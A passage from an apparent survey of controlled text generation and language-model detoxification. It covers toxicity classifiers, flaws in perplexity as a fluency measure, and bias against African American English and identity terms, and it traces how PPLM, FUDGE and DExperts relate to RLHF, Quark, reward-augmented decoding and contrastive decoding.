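- Detoxify, which they call the most used open alternative, is a classifier that anyone can download. It learned from Jigsaw's three public competitions, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories. Users reach it under a single name, and OpenAI can change the model behind that name, so old results could shift as they did with Perspective.
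- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models, from Meta and Google, that classify text according to a written policy. Their weights are public, so a researcher can keep a particular version, but the result also depends on the wording of the policy.

Recent detoxification studies have already begun to use Detoxify to measure toxicity. UniDetox in 2025 and Shao and colleagues' data-rewriting method in 2026 used it, and TIDE used it alongside Perspective. For older steering methods, though, Detoxify is a less independent measure than it seems. PPLM's toxicity classifier, GeDi's guide and both DExperts models were trained on Jigsaw data, as was Detoxify, so the steering model and Detoxify may have been trained on the same comments.

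A written policy would let researchers separate, say, threats from swearing, which a single toxicity score can't do. But studies that used different policies couldn't be compared. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights, and ask anyone who uses a language model as a judge to publish its settings and instructions. They don't test any of the replacements against these standards.

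### What perplexity leaves out

The studies also measure perplexity in different ways. Gehman and colleagues measured how well each detoxified model predicted web text written by people. They found little change and concluded that detoxification had not weakened the models, but their figures don't include PPLM. Liu and colleagues instead used GPT-2 XL to score the text each steered model generated. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because predicting human-written text doesn't test how well the model continues its own.

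Perplexity, the fluency measure, depends on the scoring model. GPT-2 XL was trained on the same documents as GPT-2 Large, so it assigns low perplexity to typical GPT-2 text. Text in another style gets a higher perplexity even if it is well written. This may be why GPT-2 XL and BERT ranked Mix and Match and PPLM differently, since each gave the better score to the method built on its own model family.

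Perplexity also rewards repetition, because a language model easily predicts words that it has just seen in the same order. Suppose a text has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.05. Its perplexity is 20. If the last five tokens instead repeat the first five, and the scoring model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity falls to

√(20 × 1.25) = 5

The text's score is four times better even though the text has become worse. The same effect improved the scores of the repetitive texts from weighted decoding in Yang and Klein's trial run. Readers can notice this in studies that also report Dist-n, provided they look at both numbers.

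Averaging can hide what a typical text is like. In their sentiment test, Liu and colleagues report a mean perplexity of 142.1 for PPLM when steering towards positive text and 181.8 towards negative text, compared with 29.3 for unsteered GPT-2. They attribute these values to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity. A single text in a hundred could be enough. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has a perplexity of 11,200, then

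(99 × 30 + 11,200) / 100 ≈ 142

The median would be 30, and averaging the logarithms and converting back would give about 32. The mean therefore doesn't show whether PPLM's texts were mostly readable with a few complete failures or worse throughout. The median alone would also be misleading, because a rare failure still matters to the user who receives it. Reporting both the median and the share of extreme values would solve the problem.

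PPLM's averages were also especially sensitive to a few texts with extreme scores, because Liu and colleagues ran the method on only a tenth of the prompts.

### What human fluency ratings add

People can notice damage that doesn't show up in perplexity, as they did with PPLM's sentiment samples in Dathathri and colleagues' study. Perplexity can also be high for text that people find fluent. In Liu and colleagues' study, raters judged DExperts' positive continuations of negative prompts to be more fluent than those of every other method, including plain GPT-2, even though DExperts' mean perplexity in the positive sentiment test was much higher than GPT-2's. A sudden turn to optimism after a gloomy opening is hard for a language model to predict, but readers don't necessarily find it badly written.

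Large differences in perplexity are a better guide to fluency than small ones. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, GeDi had a perplexity of 84.1 and DExperts 45.9, and the raters also found GeDi's text much less fluent. They separately judged whether each continuation followed logically from the prompt, and GeDi did much worse here too. This second rating is useful because a sentence can be fluent but off topic.

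Human ratings have their own weaknesses. Raters who judge a text's attribute and fluency together may let one judgement affect the other, for example by rating pleasant text as more fluent. The tests are also small, because they cost money and expose raters to abusive text. Some of the raters Welbl and colleagues hired chose to stop working on the toxic material. In Liu and colleagues' detoxification study, Perspective scored 250,000 continuations for most methods, while people compared DExperts with each rival on only 240 pairs. A sample that small could miss a real difference of several percentage points, so the finding that DExperts was as fluent as GPT-2 rules out a serious loss of fluency but not a slight one.

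## How detoxification harmed minority dialects and text about identity

Most detoxification methods rely on text that people have labelled toxic or non-toxic. Annotators often mistake African-American English (AAE), a dialect many African Americans use, for offensive language. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so words like "gay" are far more common in toxic comments than in ordinary text. Classifiers trained on such data learn to associate both the dialect and the identity words with toxicity, and steering then pushes the base model away from them.

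### Bias in the toxicity data

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and the African American English (AAE) sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

Sap and colleagues then studied two widely used sets of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity. A separate model estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.36 with the label "abusive" in the larger one. They trained a classifier on each set and compared its errors on AAE and White-Aligned English (WAE).

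| Training set | Type of error | AAE tweets | WAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Non-offensive tweet classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Non-abusive tweet classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive, hateful or spam tweet classified as none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first classifier's high false-positive rate on AAE tweets does not show in its overall accuracy, which was 94.3% on AAE tweets and 87.5% on WAE tweets. With so few errors, a false-positive rate of 46.3% is possible only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of the AAE test tweets offensive. The true rate may be higher still, because when annotators mislabelled a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier did too, the classifier was scored as correct.

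*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

To test whether the annotators were part of the cause, Sap and colleagues had new workers, about 75% of whom identified as white, rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. The first group rated AAE tweets as offensive to anyone 42.5% of the time, the second 33.1% and the third 30.1%. The labels therefore depended on what annotators knew about the speaker, but the experiment can't establish which labels were right, and some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

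*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

The problem with identity words can arise even when every label is correct. After early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man", Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, counted such words in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. The last column gives a rough estimate, based on this rate and Bayes' rule, of how often a comment containing each word was toxic.

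| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A classifier that has seen few harmless uses of "gay" can reduce its training error by treating the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

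Such a bias affects moderation only when it pushes a comment's score over the threshold for removal, but in steering it can change a word's probability every time the word is a candidate. Suppose a classifier judged texts only by whether they contained "gay". It would give a text with the word about a 42% chance of being clean, compared with about 90% for an average comment. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these values would cut the weight of "gay" relative to an average word by about half. Raising these values to the fifth power first, as GeDi does at a control strength of 5, would cut it by 98%.

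### Steering GPT-2 away from AAE

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether this happens in practice. (This is a different group from the one behind *Leashing the Inner Demons*.) They applied four methods to the 355-million-parameter GPT-2:

- DAPT
- PPLM
- GeDi, with the smallest GPT-2 as its guide
- an output filter that generates ten drafts and keeps the one its classifier scores as least toxic

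All four detoxification methods used comments from the Civil Comments platform as training data. Xu and colleagues left out comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had marked toxic, so the bias they found doesn't come from those disputed cases.

The first test measured how well each detoxified model predicted existing tweets. For dialect, Xu and colleagues used AAE tweets paired with human-written WAE versions, so the two sets had the same content. For identity, they collected tweets containing any of 26 words, such as "lesbian", "Mexican" and "Muslim", removed those that Perspective scored as toxic, and sampled 1,000 of the rest. The filtering probably made the test milder, since it removed the harmless tweets that a biased classifier was most likely to flag.

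Detoxification substantially raised perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended, but it also raised it on harmless ones, and more for African American English (AAE) and identity mentions than for White-Aligned English (WAE). PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic WAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity. The gap widened with control strength for every method tested this way. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on WAE, and the ratio rose to nearly 400 as GeDi's control strength increased.

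In the second test, the models continued the first halves of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets with 30 new tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity but usually made the text worse. More than 80% of crowdworkers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and every method except DAPT was rated less fluent.

Quality was consistently lower on AAE prompts, and relevance dropped the most. Annotators preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance half as often on AAE prompts as on WAE prompts. One pair of prompts described the same confrontation in the two dialects. GeDi continued the WAE version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

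Xu and colleagues argue that such failures would pressure AAE speakers to switch dialects when they use a language model. They also warn that avoiding identity words can stigmatise the people those words describe, citing Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Lost coverage in a larger model

Welbl and colleagues looked for the same harm in their 1.4-billion-parameter model, mainly in versions trained on filtered data rather than in steered ones. They tested topics with Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. They tested dialect with 10,000 tweets that a model had classified as AAE or WAE with at least 80% confidence. To control for how difficult each text already was, they compared each filtered model's loss with the unfiltered model's loss on the same texts.

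Filtering increased the loss on every group of texts, but unevenly, which created new gaps between groups and widened existing ones. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, while the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest for the unfiltered model, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, yet filtering increased the loss on them most.

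Even before detoxification, the language model performed worse on African American English (AAE) than on White-Aligned English (WAE). Only 0.07% of the documents in the training corpus, C4, are in AAE. The model trained on unfiltered data had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets, so its perplexity was about 2.1 times as high on AAE. Filtering the training data widened the gap.

When the prompt was an AAE tweet, the models also produced more text that Perspective scored as toxic. The table compares the unfiltered model with the most strictly filtered one. The human ratings range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over individual texts.

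| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, Perspective | Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability, Perspective | Strictly filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating | Strictly filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Welbl and colleagues conclude that the dialects had similar levels of toxicity and that the automatic scores were misleading. The conclusion about similar toxicity is less secure than it looks. If every prompt carried the same risk, toxicity probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to toxicity in about 5.0% and 3.5% of individual continuations. Raters read only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, so the human ratings have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04 and could easily miss a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

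The evidence that the scoring was biased against identity words is stronger. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After strict filtering, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Part of this rise is expected once real abuse is rarer. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

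### Which findings survive scrutiny

GeDi's ratio of 400 is the least informative of Xu and colleagues' results, because a few words that steering makes extremely unlikely can dominate perplexity. If steering divides the probability of one word in a ten-token tweet by a billion and leaves the others unchanged, perplexity rises almost eightfold. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that GeDi's AAE text was 400 times worse than its WAE text.

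Perplexity on existing tweets is also an odd measure of strong steering. It depends on the probability of the exact word a Twitter user chose, but a model generating text needs only one suitable word at each step. GeDi can give the user's word almost no probability and still have other good words available. At the default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues reported GeDi's main perplexity results at 0.3, a hundredth of the strength people normally used.

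The crowdworker test avoids this problem because people judged text that the models had written. Xu and colleagues kept each method's published settings, so GeDi presumably ran at its default strength, but they replaced its usual greedy decoding with sampling from the 50 most likely tokens. This may have made GeDi's text worse in both dialects, but that can't easily explain why it did worse on AAE. The test used only 50 prompts per dialect, which is too few to rank the four methods reliably.

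Xu and colleagues also claim, on weaker evidence, that detoxified models struggle to understand AAE. GeDi leaves the base model's processing of an AAE prompt unchanged and alters only the choice of the next word. The claim is more plausible for DAPT, which changes the weights, though the distinction matters little to a user who receives an irrelevant reply.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. The steering models were trained on website comments, while the test used tweets, and Xu and colleagues say this mismatch probably explains part of the rise in perplexity. If AAE tweets differ from website comments more than WAE tweets do, as they may, training on any comments could harm AAE more, even with perfect toxicity labels. Researchers could separate this effect from that of flawed labels by steering towards an unrelated attribute with the same comments, or by comparing DAPT on non-toxic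 comments with DAPT on a random selection, but Xu and colleagues did neither.

Welbl and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same corpus, which helps isolate the effect of filtering. The gap between AAE and WAE still grew when they removed documents with high toxicity scores. But their AAE and WAE tweets weren't matched for content, and 27.9% of the AAE tweets scored above 0.5 on Perspective, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets. Some of those tweets may really have been abusive, and a detoxified model should predict abuse less well. Xu and colleagues' paired tweets largely rule out that explanation.

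Together, the two studies make it likely that detoxification harmed AAE and text about minorities more than other text, partly because toxicity scores were biased. The size of the harm is much less certain.

A small change in perplexity, on the other hand, doesn't show that a method is fair. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that accepts an unwanted text with probability ε. For a text of n tokens, such a filter can raise the loss per token by at most

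−(ln ε) / n

Filtering multiplies the text's probability by ε and then rescales all the probabilities upwards, so the text keeps at least ε times its original probability. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens proves the bound. Suppose a filter rejects all but one in 100 million texts about female actors, so the model almost never produces one. The loss on a 100-token text of this kind still rises by no more than 0.18 per token, a small increase that is about as much as strict training-data filtering added on the cleanest C4 documents.

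Xu and colleagues left the output filter out of their perplexity test because it acts after the model has generated its candidate texts. The omission matters little, since perplexity would have been a poor way to detect the filter's bias.

### Remedies

Better labels could help with text in African American English, which annotators misjudge, but they wouldn't correct the imbalance in the data for comments that mention "gay".

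For identity words, Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples, taking 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected words. This was enough to bring the proportion of toxic text for each word into line with that of the whole dataset. They matched the passages by length because toxic comments tend to be short. They didn't need to label each passage, since a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were non-toxic.

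They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences made by inserting 51 identity words into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". For each word, they measured how much its false-positive rate differed from the overall rate. The sum of these differences fell by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages raised the sum slightly, to 77.7, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. On ordinary comments, the classifier's AUC, which measures how well it separates toxic from non-toxic comments, hardly changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959.

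Most of the measured bias remained, and the method works only for words on a list. It should still suit GeDi and DExperts well, because features shared by their wanted and unwanted classes tend to cancel. If harmless AAE and harmless mentions of minorities were as frequent in the non-toxic training text as in the toxic text, steering should penalise them less.

In Sap and colleagues' experiment, annotators labelled fewer AAE tweets offensive when they were told about the speaker. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) cautions that such information can also reinforce an annotator's prejudice. The survey describes an alternative that uses GPT-3 to convert tweets from AAE to WAE and corrects the labels accordingly. Another method scores how strongly two-word phrases are associated with each label and uses the scores to reduce bias during training. It lowered bias against Black-aligned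 tweets for every toxicity label in classifiers trained on two datasets.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) instead uses adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained to predict toxicity while making it hard for a second model to recover the dialect from the classifier's internal representation. This can reduce the classifier's reliance on dialect even when the labels are biased. Success is hard to measure, however, because some corrections will count as errors on a test set with the same biased labels.

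Even with a fairer classifier, developers still have to decide whether a model should generate reclaimed slurs, which members of some communities now use to show friendship or pride. Welbl and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a language model has no identity, though they accept that some applications may need a different rule. Their argument is about what a model writes, and doesn't justify giving worse replies to people who use AAE.

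### Reward models and moderation systems since 2024

Developers now train many chat models with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score complete replies. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against AAE. They started with 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and used a rule-based program to convert both prompts and replies into AAE. They counted a reward model as correct if it scored the preferred reply higher.

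All 17 were less accurate on the AAE versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model favoured a refusal for the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but a reply that gave a number for the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The machine-made text is a weakness of this test. AAE speakers who had assessed the pronunciation rules on other texts rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model might therefore have penalised awkward writing as well as dialect. Mire and colleagues' data support this concern. In a direct comparison, all 17 models scored the standard English text higher than the machine-made AAE, but on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six scored standard English significantly higher, while nine scored AAE significantly higher and two showed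 no significant difference. Mire and colleagues scored the human-written texts without prompts, which is unlike normal use and may have affected the result. The bias of reward models against natural AAE is therefore less clear than the first experiment suggests.

The evidence on moderation systems is more consistent. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they still relied heavily on identity words. They tended to flag harmless text containing words such as "Blacks", "Jews", "Gays" and "Muslims", as well as dialect, reclaimed terms and replies opposing hate speech. They also missed hateful messages that used coded language instead of identity words, especially messages aimed at LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities. Relying on particular words can therefore silence members of a group while failing to protect them from hate speech.

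Newer systems can follow a written policy, so in principle a community could supply its own definition of offensive language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this idea on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Chance and Chang evaluated four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and four general models, including GPT-4o, with the older Perspective for comparison.

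None of the systems agreed reliably with the community's judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Models built for moderation had no clear advantage over general ones. Chance and Chang then added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt could use these definitions, which changed their explanations more than their decisions.

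Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself. The annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which a moderation system can't tell from the text alone. Chance and Chang also counted a post as derogatory whenever Llama Guard marked it unsafe, although it could have been flagged for another reason, such as sexual content. The general models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current ones would do. But the difficulty that Sap and colleagues found in 2019 remains, because the same words can be friendly or hostile depending on who is speaking, and a written definition doesn't identify the speaker.

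## What later alignment methods took from this work

Later alignment methods use formulas very similar to those in the PPLM, FUDGE and DExperts papers. In some cases the link is documented, because the later paper cites the earlier one, reuses its materials or shares some of its authors. In others, the two groups of researchers may have started independently from the same mathematics.

### The target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

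In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2 by rewarding texts that people liked and penalising drift from the original model. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Write r(x) for the reward of a text, p for the base model and q for the model in training. The training looks for the q that maximises

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖p)

where β sets the penalty for drifting. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the best q is. Define

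q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log [q*(x)/p(x)] + β log Z, and substituting this for the reward gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q = q*, so q* is the best possible model.

If the reward r(x) is log p(a|x) and β is 1, then exp(r(x)) is p(a|x), and q* is proportional to p(x) p(a|x). Dathathri and colleagues built PPLM around this formula.

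Suppose that a base model can write only three texts, and that a classifier gives them the probabilities of being friendly shown below.

| Text | Base probability | Chance of being friendly | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

A smaller penalty weight β steers the model more strongly, so 1/β plays the same role as GeDi's control strength ω. With no penalty, the best model would write only the text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it is a flaw in the plain reinforcement-learning objective, since it would happen even with a perfect reward.

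RLHF and PPLM have the same target distribution, but researchers arrived at it separately. Some were already fine-tuning language models with a KL penalty in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues published their work on RLHF in the same year that Dathathri and colleagues published PPLM. Korbak and colleagues later pointed out the connection. They describe training as one way to approximate the target, and decoding-time methods such as rejection sampling, weighted decoding and PPLM as another.

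Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target from sampling from it, which helps in diagnosing failures. If a toxicity classifier labels harmless African-American English as abuse, the target is wrong and even a perfect sampler would reproduce the error. RLHF has the same weakness, and they cite Sap and colleagues' study when they warn that crowdworkers' biases can enter a reward model. COLD's poor control of sentiment, by contrast, was probably a sampling failure.

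The formula describes an ideal result that training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the equivalence but adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. It cites a finding that, for the same drift, the penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but not the true reward.

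### Distributional control and Quark

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) defined the target distribution explicitly and trained a model to match it. They took word lists and classifiers from PPLM for their experiments. For a yes-or-no requirement b(x), their target, like NADO's, is proportional to p(x) b(x).

They also allowed requirements on the outputs as a whole, for example that half of all generated biographies should be about women. A classifier that judges one text at a time can't enforce this, because there is nothing wrong with any single biography of a man. Let φ(x) be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The distribution that meets the requirement and stays closest to the base model is

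q*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ φ(x))

The base model, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, e^λ has to be 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, which multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman by 12.5 relative to each biography of a man. The trained model reached about 36% (35.6% in the paper's text, 36.7% in its table).

Khalifa and colleagues also tested Ziegler and colleagues' algorithm, rewarding texts that PPLM's classifier labelled very positive. Out of 10,000 samples, 4,418 were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" and 3,560 began with "Be the first to know". Under q*, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, any two texts with the same reward keep their relative proportions from the base model, so training had almost certainly ended far from the optimum. Khalifa and colleagues' own method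 has a target with the same proportions among positive texts, and each example they print from that method appeared only once.

*Quark* is more directly connected to the detoxification studies, since two of its researchers, Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi, had also worked on DExperts. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large in a repeated cycle:

1. The model writes continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API scores them.
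2. The program sorts all the texts by score into five equal groups and puts a special token for its group in front of each text.
3. The model trains on the labelled texts, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model.

In later training cycles and after training, Quark's model generates text using the token for the least toxic group. Lu, Welleck and colleagues credit CTRL's control codes as the source of these tokens. Korbak and colleagues' formula doesn't describe Quark's optimum exactly, because Quark trains on labelled samples instead of maximising the reward directly, and its penalty uses the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖q).

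On the 10,000 test prompts from the DExperts study, Quark had a toxicity probability of 0.035, compared with 0.128 for DExperts and 0.044 for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. However, Quark and PPO had both trained on Perspective's scores, and human ratings show a much smaller gap between Quark and DExperts. Raters found Quark's text less toxic than DExperts' in 14% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%. Against PPO, both figures were 12%. On story prompts it hadn't trained on, Quark's toxicity probability was 0.018, compared with 0.156 for DExperts and 0.610 for GPT-2.

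Quark needs no extra models at decoding time, so it avoids the extra computation that DExperts requires. But it changes the base model's weights, and a different attribute would require another training run.

### From prefix predictor to value function

FUDGE's classifier predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the attribute. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of predictor a value function. Two groups developed the idea in 2023, and both cite Yang and Klein.

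Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, trained the smallest GPT-2 to score unfinished texts and used it to steer larger models. Their method, RAD, considers the base model's k most likely tokens and samples from

softmax(z + βρ)

where z contains the base model's logits and ρ the scores, between 0 and 1, that the reward model gives to the text with each candidate added. In RAD, a larger β means stronger steering.

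RAD multiplies a token's probability by e^(βρ), whereas FUDGE multiplies it by the attribute's predicted probability. For two tokens that score 0.99 and 0.90, FUDGE favours the first by a factor of only 1.1, while RAD at β = 50 favours it by a factor of 90. RAD can therefore strongly favour one token over another even when both are acceptable. GeDi can too at its usual control strength of 30, where the factor for the same two scores is about 17.

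The reward model learns from every prefix of a labelled comment, as FUDGE's classifier does, but longer prefixes count for more. In a four-token text, the prefixes have weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The increasing weights make sense because a comment's first word is weak evidence of whether the whole comment will be toxic. The reward model caches its calculations for the earlier text, so it processes only one new token per candidate.

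Deng and Raffel rescored most of the older methods' outputs with the 2023 version of Perspective. They kept the published figures for PPO and Quark, reasoning that models trained on Perspective's scores would have turned out differently with a newer version. The table shows how rescoring changed toxicity probability, with RAD choosing from 20 candidates.

| Method | Earlier score | 2023 score | Perplexity as listed |
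|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.257 | 11.31 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.055 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.021 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.044 | not rescored | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.035 | not rescored | 12.47 |
| RAD, β = 50 | – | 0.014 | 13.06 |
| RAD, β = 100 | – | 0.005 | 13.70 |

Newer scoring lowered DExperts' toxicity score from 0.128 to 0.021 for the same output. It would probably have lowered the figures for PPO and Quark too, so Deng and Raffel's claim that RAD matches methods with additional training is based on an uneven comparison. RAD's lead over DExperts and GeDi on toxicity is better supported.

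The perplexities are harder to compare. The figures for GeDi and DExperts match those Liu and colleagues published, but the figure for unsteered GPT-2 is 11.31, where they reported 25.45. *Quark* also gives 11.31. In the sentiment test, both later papers list a perplexity of 25.83 for DExperts when steering towards positive text. Liu and colleagues reported 45.83, so the lower figure looks like a copying error that passed from one paper to the next.

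RAD adds relatively little computation when the base model is large. Deng and Raffel calculate that it more than triples the computation for GPT-2 Large but adds only about 3% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. These figures count arithmetic operations, and they acknowledge that storing the cached results also slows generation. Steering was weaker on LLaMA. With the steering weight β set to 100, toxicity probability fell from 0.215 to 0.081. Raising β to 500 lowered it to 0.019, but perplexity rose from 10.4 to 28.6. Deng and Raffel suggest that the different tokenizers caused the weaker steering, since the GPT-2 reward model had to score text that LLaMA had split into different tokens.

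Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, put the same kind of predictor into the framework of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Let V(s) be the average reward of the finished text if the base model continues from s. They prove that the best rule for choosing the next token, given a penalty for drifting at that step, is

q(w | s) ∝ p(w | s) exp(λ V(s, w))

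where λ is the control strength. They offer two ways to train a predictor of V. One, which they call CD-FUDGE, has the base model write complete texts and trains the predictor to output each text's final reward from every prefix. The other, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value now must equal the average value after the next token, the condition that NADO's training penalty also encourages. CD-Q can therefore learn from texts that other models or people have written.

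CD-FUDGE differs slightly from the original FUDGE. In the experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability, so V averages logarithms, while FUDGE averages probabilities. Suppose one token leads equally often to endings that are 90% and 10% likely to be acceptable, and another always leads to endings that are 40% likely to be acceptable. FUDGE gives the tokens scores of 0.5 and 0.4, which ranks the first higher. At λ = 1, CD-FUDGE gives them scores of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, and 0.4, which ranks the second higher. FUDGE's ranking agrees with Korbak and colleagues' target for whole texts. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token problem is more restrictive than the whole-text problem that RLHF tries to solve.

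Mudgal and colleagues' most practical contribution may be a compromise between steering and reranking. Later papers call reranking best-of-K, where K is the number of complete drafts. In the blockwise version, the base model writes K short continuations, the predictor picks one, and the process repeats from there. A 40-token reply in blocks of four tokens involves ten choices. With K = 4, the base model writes 160 tokens in total, the same as in best-of-four, but the predictor can select good continuations throughout the reply. Mudgal and colleagues report the same reward as best-of-K with a K up to ten times smaller. A user can also start reading once the first block is chosen.

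### Subtracting one model's logits from another's

In 2022, Li, Holtzman and colleagues, in *Contrastive Decoding*, used a subtraction like the one in DExperts to make ordinary text better, with no attribute in view. They scored each token by

log p(w | s) − log p⁻(w | s)

where p is a large model and p⁻ a small one from the same family, such as OPT with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. Small models repeat themselves and lose the thread more often than large ones, so subtracting the small model's preferences penalises those faults. Neither model needs any tuning.

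The contrastive decoding score is closely related to the version of DExperts without an expert. That version's logits, (1 + α)z − αz⁻, rank tokens by log p + α(log p − log p⁻). As α grows, the second term dominates and the ranking approaches that of contrastive decoding. Both methods have to guard against unlikely tokens. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the fragment "NetMessage" had a probability of three in a billion under the large model but was tens of thousands of times less likely under the small one, so it got the highest score. Contrastive decoding therefore considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable token. DExperts uses nucleus sampling for the same purpose.

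Contrastive decoding shares a formula with DExperts, but that doesn't prove it came from DExperts. Li and colleagues point out that if the two models are the same and one gets less context, their rule becomes an objective that dialogue researchers proposed in 2016, five years before DExperts. In long text, human judges preferred the coherence of contrastive decoding to that of nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse.

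*PREADD* (2023) gets its contrast from a prompt, as Schick and colleagues did. It computes how much an instruction placed before the text changes each token's log-probability, then multiplies that change by a control strength. A strength of 1 is ordinary prompting, and a higher strength exaggerates the instruction's effect.

Proxy-tuning, from 2024, is a clear descendant of DExperts. Alisa Liu led both projects, and the rule is DExperts' with α = 1:

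softmax(z + z⁺ − z⁻)

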